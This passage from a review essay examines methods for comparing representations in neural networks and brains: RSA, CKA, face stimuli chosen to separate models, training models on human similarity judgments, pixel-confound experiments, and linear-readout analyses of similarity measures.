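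Here ψ measures how well two networks' distances between the paired faces correlate. The second copy of m has the same training but different random starting weights. Including it steers the search away from faces on which two copies of the same network disagree, because those faces can't show the effect of training. The exponential makes the search focus mostly on separating models that are still easy to confuse. Raising x from −0.1 to 0 improves the score about seven times as much as raising it from 0.1 to 0.2.

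A computer then gradually adjusted the faces to raise the average score across all the networks and their layers, with constraints to keep the pictures looking like faces. In simulations, the chosen pairs identified the true network more often than random pairs. These simulations were a stricter test than Avitan and Golan's in one respect, because the artificial data came from a separately trained copy of the network.

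The experiment had 864 participants and three kinds of face: synthetic faces seen from the front, synthetic faces turned to different angles, and photorealistic faces from the image generator StyleGAN3. For each kind, some participants saw random pairs and others saw chosen pairs. Participants sorted six pairs at a time from most to least different. Guo and colleagues compared each person's order with the order of the distances in a network's layer. They did not fit the networks to human judgments, but they used other participants' data to choose the best layer for each network. The comparison therefore tested the networks' internal distances directly, though only for some pairs rather than a full RDM.

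| Faces | Leaders on random pairs | Leaders on chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, frontal | No significant differences | Inverse rendering, object categories, and both face networks trained on photographs |
| Synthetic, turned | Inverse rendering, identification (synthetic), autoencoder (photographs) | Inverse rendering, autoencoder (photographs) |
| Photorealistic | Identification (photographs) | Identification (photographs), object categories |

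On random frontal faces, no two networks differed significantly. On the chosen frontal faces, four networks clearly beat the other two, the identification network and the autoencoder trained on synthetic faces. The chosen pairs also enlarged existing differences. For turned heads, inverse rendering's lead over that autoencoder grew from 0.07 to 0.31 (in transformed correlations, which are close to ordinary ones when correlations are small).

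Within each kind of face, the networks ranked in largely the same order on the chosen pairs as on random pairs. This suggests that the chosen pairs mostly magnified real differences between the networks, which eases the concern that such faces are too unusual to tell us about ordinary perception.

However, the best model depended on the kind of face. The identification network trained on photographs came first on photorealistic faces but was among the weakest on random pairs of turned synthetic heads. Testing only one kind of face would have given a clear but misleading answer about which training produces human-like representations. When Guo and colleagues pooled all the conditions, three models did better than the rest, with no significant difference among them: inverse rendering, identification from photographs and object categorisation.

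The best layer also depended on the type of face. Middle layers did best on frontal faces, and late layers did best on photorealistic faces, at least in the two networks that did well on the photorealistic set. This counts against the idea that any one layer of these networks corresponds to the geometry behind human judgments. Guo and colleagues suggest that people's readout may draw on several levels of processing. All six networks also fell short of the noise ceiling, by more on chosen pairs than on random ones.

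The method looks for faces that separate particular candidates, so adding a seventh model might require different faces. Guo and colleagues used only one architecture, and they left the networks unfitted to isolate the effect of training. Their experiment is good evidence that chosen stimuli improve comparisons between unfitted models. It did not test whether such stimuli would also stop a flexible W from hiding the differences between models. Running Avitan and Golan's contests on chosen triplets could test this.

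### Training human similarity into models

Some researchers use human choices to train a model rather than to evaluate it. They want to make the model more human-like, so it matters less whether the original was the right one. But it still matters whether training changes the model's internal geometry or only its answers.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, first used linear probing to transform SigLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures. They used the same kind of penalty as Avitan and Golan, and fitted the transformation to choice probabilities estimated by VICE instead of to single choices. The transformed network, which they call the teacher, matched 61.7% of the THINGS choices, up from 44.2%. The noise ceiling was 66.7%.

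They then used the teacher to sort ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters and drew ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. The teacher gave a probability for each possible choice. They fine-tuned other networks, the students, to reproduce these probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights. This turned a limited set of human choices into a much larger training set.

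Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the retrained networks on new odd-one-out choices from 473 people. On triplets from three different broad categories, the original networks matched the majority choice 36% to 57% of the time, and the retrained networks matched it 66% to 69% of the time. On the same triplets, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and human response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5 after retraining, so the retrained networks tended to be less certain when people took longer to answer. This correlation is useful evidence because two models can make the same choices but be uncertain about different ones.

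They also used RSA to check the internal geometry, and found that the students' representations matched human ratings and screen arrangements better than before. Pictures from the same basic category tended to move closer together, while those from different broad categories moved apart. In one of the original networks, lizards lay near some plants and fruits with similar colours or textures. After training, they lay near other animals. The method built in part of this reorganisation, since the triplets came from the teacher's clusters, but that alone can't explain the match with separate human data.

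The design also makes the mismatch found in the face experiment less likely, because the students' choices are computed from inner products between their representations. With no decision block in between, training on choice probabilities directly changes the geometry. The human geometry in these checks still comes from judgments, so the results don't show that the students resemble the human visual system at earlier stages.

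Retraining also made the students' geometries much more similar to one another, as fitting did in Avitan and Golan's study. This is useful for building a human-like model, but it makes the retrained networks less useful for finding out which kind of original training resembles human learning.

Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models ignore the context of a judgment. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) addresses part of this problem by collecting triplet judgments separately for different visual aspects and training a model to predict similarity for a specified aspect. It compares this model with other methods on agreement with human judgments, which is a measure of behavioural alignment.

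Internal checks matter more for models that answer in words, because many layers separate the representation of a picture from the answer. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) trained several vision-language models on 80,000 THINGS triplets. For each triplet, they had a language model write an explanation based on the dimension of the human embedding that most affected the predicted choice. The vision-language models then learned to produce both the explanation and the choice.

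The smallest version of Qwen3-VL matched 53% of held-out human choices when it reasoned step by step, and 57% after training. The largest improved by less than one point. A related model, Qwen2.5-VL, matched 56.6% before training, 56.2% after training on choices alone, and 59.3% after training with explanations, so the explanations seem to matter. But they are an imperfect record of human reasons, and a separate model rated only about 70% of a sample of them as logically valid.

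E and colleagues also compared similarity tables for 48 objects. The correlation between Qwen2.5-VL's table and the human one rose from 0.73 to 0.81. They call this behavioural representational geometry. Both tables come from choices, so the improvement is in how closely the model matches human behaviour.

Their evidence about internal geometry comes from fMRI. They recorded Qwen3-VL's internal activity just after it had processed each photograph, computed an RDM from that activity and compared it with RDMs from small regions of four people's brains. The match improved in all four people, including in visual areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. The model was told only to describe the picture, so the change was not limited to the odd-one-out task.

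This is encouraging, but the maps of the improvement can't show where the match got worse, because E and colleagues replaced negative changes, which they describe as tiny, with values near zero. A larger concern is that the training also included about 229,000 other examples, such as captions for photographs from COCO, the source of the photographs used in the brain scans. Some of the improvement over the original model may come from those examples rather than from human similarity choices. Training a model only on the other examples would be a suitable control.

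The brain comparison also does not show how well the model's internal distances match human similarity judgments. The earlier Qwen2-VL's choices matched those judgments much better than its activations did. Measuring how well each matches before and after training, using the same 48 objects, would show whether the new method narrows that gap or mainly improves the choices.

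## How systems that use different features can have matching geometries

A high RDM correlation can also mislead because two systems may arrange the same items alike while responding to entirely different features of them. Fodor and Lepore illustrated this possibility in 1999 with imaginary people. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) built networks that had similar geometries but used different features. Some of them matched monkey and human visual cortex as well as ordinary networks did.

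### Confounds between distances

Suppose one system represents only an object's glossiness, and another represents only its overall shape. Balloons and light bulbs are alike in both respects, while dogs differ from light bulbs in both. The two systems will have similar RDMs for a set of such objects. The table gives made-up values, using roundness as a stand-in for shape.

| | Gloss | Roundness |
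|---|---|---|
| Balloon | 9 | 10 |
| Light bulb | 10 | 8 |
| Dog | 2 | 2 |
| Sheep | 1 | 3 |
| Knife | 10 | 1 |
| Ball of wool | 1 | 9 |

We define the distance between two objects as the difference between their values. For the balloon, light bulb, dog and sheep, the gloss distances and the roundness distances have a Pearson correlation of 0.85. Replacing the light bulb with the knife and the sheep with the ball of wool lowers the correlation to −0.49, although neither system has changed.

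An ordinary confound is a feature that occurs with the one a researcher cares about, such as grass in photographs of cows. For systems that use different features to have matching RDMs, the distances between items on one feature also have to follow the distances on the other. Dujmović and colleagues call this a second-order confound. They call a high RDM correlation that it produces between such systems a *mimic effect*. A *modulation effect* is a change in the correlation between the same two systems when researchers test them on different items.

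Their simplest simulation shows both effects with two formulas. Each object is a point in a plane, and each system has its own kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two objects' representations directly from the objects' positions:

$$\kappa_1(x,y)=e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}\qquad\qquad\kappa_2(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

The first similarity measure depends only on the straight-line distance between the objects, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls as that distance grows. The second depends only on the angle between the objects, measured from the origin.

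In one data set, 50 birds and 50 bicycles form separate clusters centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1). These centres are 9.9 apart and their directions from the origin differ by 76 degrees, so both systems separate the clusters and the systems' similarity tables correlate highly. In another data set, dogs and aeroplanes form clusters centred on (1, 1) and (8, 8). These centres are also 9.9 apart but lie in the same direction from the origin, so the second system can't separate the clusters and the correlation is low.

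The high correlation for birds and bicycles is largely to be expected. A hundred points in two equal clusters form 2,450 pairs within clusters and 2,500 between them. Two systems that keep the clusters apart will both place the within-cluster pairs closer together than the between-cluster pairs, whatever features they use.

### Networks that rely on one pixel

Real networks process thousands of pixels and sort pictures into many categories, which might make an accidental match less likely. Dujmović and colleagues therefore trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten categories such as dogs, ships and aeroplanes. They computed the typical distance between each pair of categories in the last convolutional layer of this normal network.

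The researchers then used a search to find ten positions in the picture, one per category, whose distances from one another correlated above 0.9 with the distances between categories in the network. If ships were close to aeroplanes in the network's geometry, their positions in the picture were also close. The researchers added a single pixel to every photograph at its category's position and trained new networks on the altered photographs.

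These networks learned to use only the pixel. They sorted altered photographs perfectly but did no better than guessing when the pixel was missing. The normal network was equally accurate with and without it.

Dujmović and colleagues compared the networks using 50 test photographs. On photographs altered to include the pixel, the RDM correlation between the pixel networks and the normal network approached the noise ceiling and was about as high as the correlation between two normal networks. On photographs without the pixel, the correlation between the pixel networks and the normal network was low.

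The match depended on where the pixels were placed. The researchers trained other networks with pixel positions that were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the normal network's distances. These networks also relied entirely on the pixel, but their RDM correlations were much lower. Because the pixel networks had started from weights trained on ordinary photographs, they might still have represented objects normally in this layer and used the pixel only in the final classification step. But if ordinary object features had produced the match, changing the pixel positions would not have affected the correlations.

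The choice of test photographs made a match easier to obtain. The test used the five photographs in each category that produced the most typical activity for that category, so differences within categories were small. About 92% of the pairs also came from different categories. The comparison therefore mostly tested whether the networks arranged the ten categories alike, and the researchers had placed the pixels to ensure that they did.

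### Matching monkey and human cortex

The next experiment used recordings from the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of two macaques that had seen 3,200 images of animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruit, planes and tables. This set was too small for a network to learn to rely on a single pixel, so Dujmović and colleagues used a white patch of five by five pixels. They placed the patches so that the distances between them followed the distances between categories in the IT recordings. The networks trained with patches started from random weights, so they retained nothing from earlier training on ordinary photographs.

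The patch networks matched monkey IT about as well as networks trained on ImageNet and the unaltered images. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* found no significant difference between them (p = 0.38) in a test that used only the 28 distances between the eight categories. When the comparison used the distances between all 3,200 images instead, the patch networks scored higher than the networks trained on unaltered images. Networks trained with uncorrelated or negatively correlated patch positions scored significantly lower, as did all the patch networks when the patch was missing.

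In these experiments, the researchers had copied a known geometry into the pictures. Nobody designs natural confounds, so the last experiment used only the way categories nest inside one another. Cats and dogs are both animals, and they probably resemble each other more than they resemble ships in shape, colour and texture, so many different features could follow the same hierarchy.

Dujmović and colleagues tested whether systems that use different features can have matching geometries, using 910 pictures in six categories: human faces, human bodies, animal faces, animal bodies, natural objects and artificial objects. They chose the position of one pixel for each category by hand, without using brain data. Pixels for animate things were closer to each other than to pixels for inanimate things, and pixels for faces were closer to each other than to pixels for bodies. They made five such arrangements,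 and trained other networks with a random pixel position for each category.

The test pictures were the 92 from Kriegeskorte and colleagues' comparison of humans and monkeys. Networks trained on the hierarchical pixels matched human IT as well as normally trained networks did (p = 0.65), and significantly better than networks trained on randomly positioned pixels. When the pixel was missing, the two kinds of network trained with pixels scored the same.

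A network that uses only the position of a pixel can score as well as a normally trained network, even if both fall well short of the noise ceiling. The result mainly undermines the argument that reaching a certain score shows that a normal network processes pictures somewhat as people do.

The pixel networks would probably fail a test within categories. The pixel is in the same position in every picture of a category, so a network can't use it to tell two human faces apart. But the categories in such a test would have to be narrow. The match that Kriegeskorte and colleagues found between the two species among pictures of humans could partly reflect the split between faces and bodies, which hierarchical pixels also produce. The species did not match within human faces alone, where the pixel would not help.

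### How artificial the confounds are

Ordinary photographs of animals don't have a telltale pixel in the corner. A further problem with the brain experiments is that the monkeys and people saw the original pictures, while the networks processed versions with added pixels or patches. When the networks received the same pictures as the brains, as is normal in RSA, those trained to match monkey IT scored low.

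This weakens the demonstration but doesn't invalidate it. A tiny patch would probably have changed the brain responses very little, just as it didn't affect the normal network's accuracy. A natural confound would also be in the pictures shown to both systems, so the usual procedure would not reveal it.

Dujmović and colleagues write that the mistaken inference is "not just possible but also probable", but they acknowledge that their findings can't establish whether confounds are driving the similarity in existing studies. The second statement summarizes their evidence better, because the hierarchy experiment makes natural confounds plausible but doesn't identify one.

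Texture is the best candidate for a feature that networks and people use differently even though their geometries match. *The pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, notes that networks trained on ImageNet often classify pictures by shortcuts such as texture, whereas people rely mainly on shape. Yet these networks' RDMs correlate highly with those of human and monkey IT. A confound between texture distances and shape distances would explain this. It would also make sense if the networks represented both features but relied on texture to assign labels, because a classifier need not use everything in the layer below.

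There is better evidence for the modulation effect outside experiments that plant pixels in images. Dujmović and colleagues cite work by Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, who found that the reported correspondence between network layers and the stages of human visual processing did not hold for some natural and artificial stimuli. In *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) used the same monkey recordings to investigate which visual features allow networks to predict brain activity. They conclude that good predictions are not a good measure of alignment. Because they studied fitted predictions rather than RDM correlations, their work suggests that RSA is not the only method with this weakness.

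Standard statistical methods don't solve the problem. Cross-validation checks a result on new pictures, but if glossy objects are round throughout the data set, the new pictures will have the same confound. Researchers can remove a feature's influence by regression or balance the feature across categories, but only if they know which feature to measure. Dujmović and colleagues say they know of no statistical method that can completely remove unknown confounds from sets of natural images.

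In a shorter paper, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues (2024) recommend altering the images in ways that a theory specifies. For gloss and shape, this would mean adding shiny knives and balls of wool. If a network still matches the brain when the two features vary separately, that confound can't be responsible for the match.

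### Agreement on broad categories

Confounds can also produce similar geometries when they are not hidden. If the items come from many categories, two networks can have similar geometries mainly because both tell the categories apart. *Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) argues that centered kernel alignment (CKA) then measures the networks' shared competence at the task more than detailed similarity between their representations.

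The argument starts from a table X with one row of activations per picture. Re-Align's *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction* splits it into two parts, X = M + W. Each row of M is the average activity for the picture's category, and W contains the differences between individual pictures and their category average. With H as the centring matrix, the centred similarity table is

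$$K_c=H\left(MM^{\mathsf T}+MW^{\mathsf T}+WM^{\mathsf T}+WW^{\mathsf T}\right)H$$

When the categories are well separated, the first term is much larger than the others. CKA multiplies corresponding cells of two such tables, so large terms count disproportionately. Suppose two networks have the same category term, unrelated terms for individual pictures, and no cross terms. If the category term is three times as large as the other (measured by the square root of the sum of its squared cells), the CKA is

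$$\frac{3^2}{3^2+1^2}=0.9$$

These networks have only the categories in common. If all the pictures come from one category, every row of M is the same, so centring reduces M to zero. Only the last term remains, and the networks' CKA falls to zero. RDM correlations can have the same problem, because distances between categories can make up most of the variation in an RDM.

Re-Align (2026), a workshop on comparing representations, applied this idea in a contest. Entrants in one track had to find 1,000 images on which 141 vision models would have the lowest average CKA. The winning entry started with 6,250 photographs of 118 dog breeds and seven related wild species, then used a search to select the 1,000 on which a smaller group of 25 models disagreed most. The average CKA across the contest's models was about 0.45 on the selected photographs.

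The search also selected photographs for low CKA, so it is hard to say how much of this disagreement comes from restricting the category. A set of 1,000 randomly chosen dogs would separate the two effects. The runner-up's average CKA was only 0.005 higher. The score of 0.45 may also overstate how much the models agreed about dogs. By the approximation from Murphy and colleagues, two unrelated random systems with 1,000 units each would score about 0.50 on 1,000 items. Trained networks usually vary along fewer directions than random ones, which reduces this bias, but a debiased score would be more informative.

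The contest's other track asked for the 20 models with the highest average CKA. Re-Align's *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph* describes the winning entry, a set of mostly small convolutional networks that averaged 0.76, compared with 0.56 for a baseline set. The entrants had expected vision transformers to agree most, but a set of vision transformers did much worse in preliminary tests. The entrants suggest that small networks have too little capacity to develop distinctive representations, so these networks share little beyond what the task requires.

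This explanation is less certain than the mathematics. The winning set includes VGG-11, which has more than 100 million weights. Another entry, Re-Align's *Architecture-Homogeneous Model Selection for Representational Alignment*, reached 0.73 and attributes high CKA to similar architectures. The contest didn't vary capacity while holding architecture fixed, so its results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

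The match between coarsely trained networks and human judgments could come partly from how sharply these networks separate categories. Mehta and Bonner compared how AlexNet and a similar network trained on only four coarse classes arranged 50,000 photographs. Along the two main directions of variation in each network, the four classes overlapped in AlexNet but occupied separate regions in the coarsely trained network.

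Comparing items within a category addresses this, but it shouldn't replace the comparison across categories. People do distinguish animals from vehicles when they organise objects, and a model without that division would miss something important. Reporting both scores would show whether a match extends beyond the broad divisions. When items have no clear categories, researchers can instead remove the largest directions of variation and repeat the analysis. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) does this when comparing language models with brain responses to text, to test whether a few dominant directions produce the match.

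Some evidence suggests that networks share more than broad categories. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* also tested video and language models, and found that their local neighbourhoods became more alike as the models improved, although calibrated scores for the whole geometry showed no such trend. But a dog's nearest neighbours may all be other dogs, so matching neighbourhoods can still partly reflect shared categories.

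### Geometry and mechanism

Defenders of RSA can reply that the method was only meant to test geometry, so the pixel networks are not false positives, because their geometry did match that of the normal network on the altered pictures. Geometry also matters in its own right because, as Schütt and colleagues point out, the full set of distances captures what information is available to any linear decoder, provided that the distances account for noise. According to Dujmović and colleagues, Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen treat which neurons carry the information as a detail that can be set aside, since a readout that depends only on the geometry doesn't require that detail.

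This reply is correct about what RSA measures, and Dujmović and colleagues accept it; they write that their results are "not an indictment of RSA per se". They object to inferring similar processing from similar geometry. They cite a 2015 review in which Kriegeskorte described networks' internal representations as "highly similar to representations in human and nonhuman primate IT cortex". Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that many authors use such phrases as shorthand for similar geometry, but readers can easily take them to mean more. They also quote a paper that treats matching RDMs as evidence that the demands of recognising objects produced the hierarchy of representations in the human brain, which is a claim about causes.

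Representational similarity analysis leaves out which neuron does what, which is harmless for many purposes, but it also leaves out whether a system responds to gloss or shape, which vision scientists usually want to know.

A more radical defence is that representation consists only of relations of similarity, as Edelman argued. If so, systems with the same geometry have the same representations by definition, whatever features they use. The modulation effect makes this hard to apply. A normal network and a pixel network would represent pictures alike when the pixels are present and differently when they are absent, so any claim that the networks share representations would have to specify the items. A defender could answer that the relevant geometry covers all possible items, which would distinguish the two networks. But no experiment can test all possible items, so an RDM correlation would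 still be only partial evidence.

In a further objection from philosophy, *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024) argues that different similarity measures identify different mechanisms as the ones networks and brains share, and that nothing in RSA determines which is relevant to recognising objects.

Layers inside a language model can also show a clear geometry without using it for the computation. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) studied how models represent numbers on either side of a change in the number of digits, such as 9 and 10. The geometry showed this boundary most clearly in middle and late layers. But changing the activity along the category direction in those layers altered the models' confidence by only 0.01 to 0.06, so the computation took place elsewhere.

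Geometry can still be informative about behaviour. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) found that linear CKA and another measure of overall geometry were among the best at separating trained networks from untrained ones. This is useful, but only modestly so here, because the pixel networks were trained too.

### Better stimuli and competing models

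The most practical defence is that good experiments use more than one score from one set of pictures. Researchers can compare several models based on different hypotheses and choose pictures for which the models' predictions differ. Dujmović and colleagues recommend this themselves, along with testing on a wider variety of data sets. They also support building an RDM directly from a hypothesis, such as that brightness alone explains the differences between brain responses, and checking how well it fits.

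Their own results support the recommendation, because the pixel networks equalled normal ones on one set of pictures and failed on another. The modulation effect makes any single score less trustworthy, but it also lets researchers discover that two systems differ. Specially made images can do this in studies of brains too. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) used them in *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* to reveal differences between models that high scores on natural images had concealed.

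The defence depends on comparing the right models, though. If every candidate responds to texture, pictures chosen to separate the candidates may not separate texture from shape. The best model of those tested may then still use the wrong features.

Another check is to compare patterns of scores across several brain regions. Höfling et al. (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, conclude that the usual measures may be enough to find models that predict brain activity, but that claims about shared algorithms need stronger evidence, including evidence that a model reproduces the pattern of alignment between regions. This test is harder to pass than matching one region, because a confound that reproduces one region's geometry may not reproduce the relations among several.

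### The case against RSA as a general principle

Ramirez (2026), in *Why “Convergent Evidence” and “Representational Similarity Analysis” Fail as Methodological Principles*, goes further than Dujmović and colleagues, in a conference abstract that concentrates on measurement instead of stimuli. RSA's users often assume that distances survive the move from neurons to voxels or electrodes. Ramirez traces this confidence to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about projecting n points onto k random directions. All the distances, suitably rescaled, keep their values to within a relative error ε if k is at least roughly

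$$\frac{\log n}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The theorem doesn't guarantee that two instruments will record the same geometry, because a scanner doesn't take random projections. Voxels average over neighbouring neurons, and researchers then select and normalise the data. Ramirez adds that cosine and correlation distances discard the length of an activity pattern, which often carries information. Different but plausible assumptions about noise can also reverse the conclusion. The proposed remedy is an explicit forward model, which specifies how a hypothesised neural code, the noise and the instrument would together produce the recorded data.

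Schütt and colleagues showed with simulated voxels that the warning about measurement is well founded. It is a reason to include the instrument in the model before computing the model's RDM, which RSA allows, but it doesn't show that comparing RDMs is useless once researchers have done this. The warning is also much weaker when both systems are artificial networks, because researchers can read their activations exactly.

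Ramirez also criticizes convergent evidence, the practice of trusting a conclusion because several methods agree on it. Calling this incoherent as a general criterion seems too strong, since methods with different weaknesses can correct one another. But the criticism does apply to Dujmović and colleagues' recommendation to combine RSA with CKA and other similarity measures. If every glossy object in the pictures is also round, all these measures may show a match for the same wrong reason. Changing the pictures would be a better test than adding another measure. A forward model of the instrument wouldn't remove this confound either, unless it also included hypotheses about which features of the pictures each system uses.

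## What a matching geometry leaves unknown about how a system works

If a network's RDM closely matches a brain region's, and well-chosen stimuli have shown that both respond to the same features, we know a good deal about which items each system can tell apart. We still don't know how the coding is divided among each system's units, how later stages use the representation, or how the system will respond to inputs unlike those tested. The score also depends most on the features that produce the largest distances, which may not be the ones that most affect the output.

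### How units divide the work

Two hypothetical layers of four units process handwritten digits. The table shows each unit's output, where p is the amount of curved line in a digit and q is the amount of straight line.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised layer | p | p | q | q |
| Mixed layer | p | (p + q)/√2 | q | (q − p)/√2 |

If two digits differ by Δp in the amount of curved line and Δq in the amount of straight line, the squared distance between them is 2(Δp)² + 2(Δq)² in both layers. The RDMs are identical because the mixed layer is a rotated version of the specialised one. But damage would affect the layers differently. Losing units 1 and 2 removes all information about curves from the specialised layer, whereas in the mixed layer the remaining units, 3 and 4, are enough to work out both p and q.

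In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) compare how units are organised. Whereas RSA treats each item as a point with one coordinate per unit, they treat each unit as a point with one coordinate per item, so units with similar responses lie close together. In practice, they compress the responses and then build a map of the units from each unit's near neighbours.

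We can measure the distance between two units as the standard deviation of the difference between their outputs. If p and q vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, two pairs of units in the specialised layer are at distance 0 and the other four are at 1.41. In the mixed layer, three pairs are at 0.77, two at 1.41 and one at 1.85.

To compare two such sets of distances without knowing which unit corresponds to which, Bertram and colleagues use the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, a relative of the Wasserstein distance from the face experiment:

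$$\mathrm{GW}=\sqrt{\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,i',j,j'}\left(C_{ii'}-D_{jj'}\right)^2\pi_{ij}\,\pi_{i'j'}}$$

C holds the distances between units in one system, D holds those in the other, and π<sub>ij</sub> is how much of unit i is paired with unit j. The formula finds the pairing that makes the two sets of distances agree best and measures the disagreement that remains. Bertram and colleagues convert this into a similarity score. A score of 1 means the units are organised in the same way, and 0 means they are as different as a population whose units all respond alike.

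### Digit classifiers with specialised units

They then trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, half of them with an extra loss that makes units specialise. For each unit i in a layer of 800, the procedure finds the digit that excites it most and the set P(i) of other units that prefer the same digit. The unit's contribution to the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{k\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_k/\tau)}{\sum_{j\ne i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/\tau)}$$

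where z<sub>i</sub> lists the unit's responses to a batch of pictures, scaled to length 1, and τ is a temperature. The loss is small when units that prefer the same digit respond alike and other units respond differently. Bertram and colleagues multiplied it by 10 and added it to the ordinary classification loss. They trained 20 networks of each kind from different starting weights.

The table compares the two kinds of network. The first three scores measure similarity to ordinary networks.

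| | Ordinary networks | Specialised networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Similarity of unit organisation | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on clear pictures | 98.6% | 98.3% |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred pictures | 31.8% | 28.2% |

The fall from 0.958 to 0.502 mostly confirms that the training worked, since the extra loss directly changes what this score measures. The more informative finding is that the RSA score hardly moved. One reason is that about 90% of the pairs of test pictures show two different digits, which any accurate classifier has to keep apart.

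RSA is somewhat sensitive to the change. When Bertram and colleagues varied the strength of the extra loss, the RSA score against an ordinary network fell from 0.997 with a very weak loss to 0.968 at the strength in the table and 0.897 at five times that strength. At the strength in the table, the change in geometry is no larger than the usual difference between two ordinary networks with different starting weights, so a comparison across networks doesn't reveal it.

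Bertram and colleagues also estimated how much each unit contributes to the score for each digit, by multiplying the unit's output by the effect that a small change in that output would have on the score. In ordinary networks, the contributions were spread about as widely as if 372 of the 800 units had contributed equally, compared with 316 in specialised networks. The specialised networks also relied less on the same units for different digits, with an average overlap of 0.41 rather than 0.46. The clearest difference was in the 32 filters that produce the layer's outputs. Filters with similar weights were more likely to prefer the same digit in the specialised networks, where a correlation-like score for this tendency was 0.50, compared with 0.28 in ordinary networks.

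Bertram and colleagues conclude that the networks have "fundamentally different internal architectures", but most of these differences are modest. They acknowledge that the extra loss changes both how sharply units respond and how they connect, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. They also haven't tested whether their measure tracks known differences in circuits between separate systems, such as a model and a brain.

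### Small samples of neurons

The same researchers looked at recordings from the mouse retina and primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process visual input. On the map of units, retinal cells form separate clusters that match known cell types, while V1 neurons form a continuum.

Two kinds of sample, each with about 100 cells, were drawn from 1,139 retinal cells and 630 V1 neurons. One kind contained 50 cells spread across the map and one neighbour of each. The other contained 10 cells and nine neighbours of each, which left most of the map unsampled. RDMs from the spread-out samples correlated with the full population's at 0.89 in the retina and 0.91 in V1. RDMs from the clustered samples correlated at least as well, at 0.95 and 0.93.

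Recordings from five areas of mouse visual cortex in the Allen Brain Observatory, a public data set, gave similar results. The scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.88 for moving stripes and from 0.97 to 0.99 for a film, and differed little between the two kinds of sample. The measure of unit organisation did differ between them, which is unsurprising because the researchers had chosen the cells by their positions on the map.

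A model that reproduced only a few kinds of neuron might therefore match the RDM of a whole region. But samples of neurons that contribute little to the population's main direction of variation scored much lower. In a network built to predict neural activity, the clustered sample also scored lower than the spread-out one (0.75 against 0.88). All these comparisons are between a population and part of itself, so they show how redundant a population is, not how often two separate systems match despite working differently.

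### What a linear readout could recover

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows what we can infer about a system's function from a similarity score. Its main result concerns CKA, and therefore also applies to the form of RSA that gives the same score.

Put a system's activations for M items in the rows of a matrix X, after subtracting each unit's average. Now give every item a target value, such as 1 for animals and −1 for everything else, and list these values in z. A linear readout gives each unit a weight and adds up the weighted outputs. Harvey and colleagues choose the weights w that maximise

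$$\frac{1}{M}z^{\mathsf T}Xw-\frac{b}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The first term rewards outputs that follow the target, and the second penalises large weights. The best weights are w = Xᵀz/(bM), so the readout's outputs are K<sub>X</sub>z, where K<sub>X</sub> = XXᵀ/(bM). A second system with activations Y gives K<sub>Y</sub>z. Multiplying corresponding outputs and adding them up measures how well the two readouts agree on this target:

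$$z^{\mathsf T}K_XK_Y\,z$$

The last step averages over many random targets whose values have variance 1 and are uncorrelated between items. The average is tr(K<sub>X</sub>K<sub>Y</sub>), and dividing it by √(tr(K<sub>X</sub>K<sub>X</sub>) tr(K<sub>Y</sub>K<sub>Y</sub>)) gives exactly the CKA. A high CKA therefore means that the best linear readouts of the two systems give similar outputs on average over random targets.

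Geometries A and B show how this average behaves. Four items have three independent contrasts: a against b, c against d, and the pair ab against the pair cd. The table shows how strongly each geometry's readout reproduces each contrast (leaving out the constant bM), and the product of the two strengths.

| Contrast | Geometry A | Geometry B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | 0.5 | 8 | 4 |
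| c against d | 8 | 0.5 | 4 |
| ab against cd | 20.75 | 20.75 | 430.6 |

The products add up to 438.6, and about 98% of that comes from the contrast between the two pairs. The squared strengths in either column add up to 494.8, and 438.6/494.8 gives the CKA of 0.89 from earlier. A later stage that had to tell a from b would get a signal 16 times as strong from geometry B, but this difference hardly affects the score.

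Other measures correspond to other penalties. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the directions in two systems that correlate best, penalises large outputs instead of large weights. A readout can then amplify a weak signal without a larger penalty, so geometries A and B get a perfect score. The Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of points onto the other and measures the remaining mismatch, is stricter than CKA. Harvey and colleagues prove that when this distance is small (after suitable scaling of the activations), the readouts must be similar. But the readouts can also be similar when the distance is large, if the difference between the two systems is spread over many dimensions.

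### What later stages actually use

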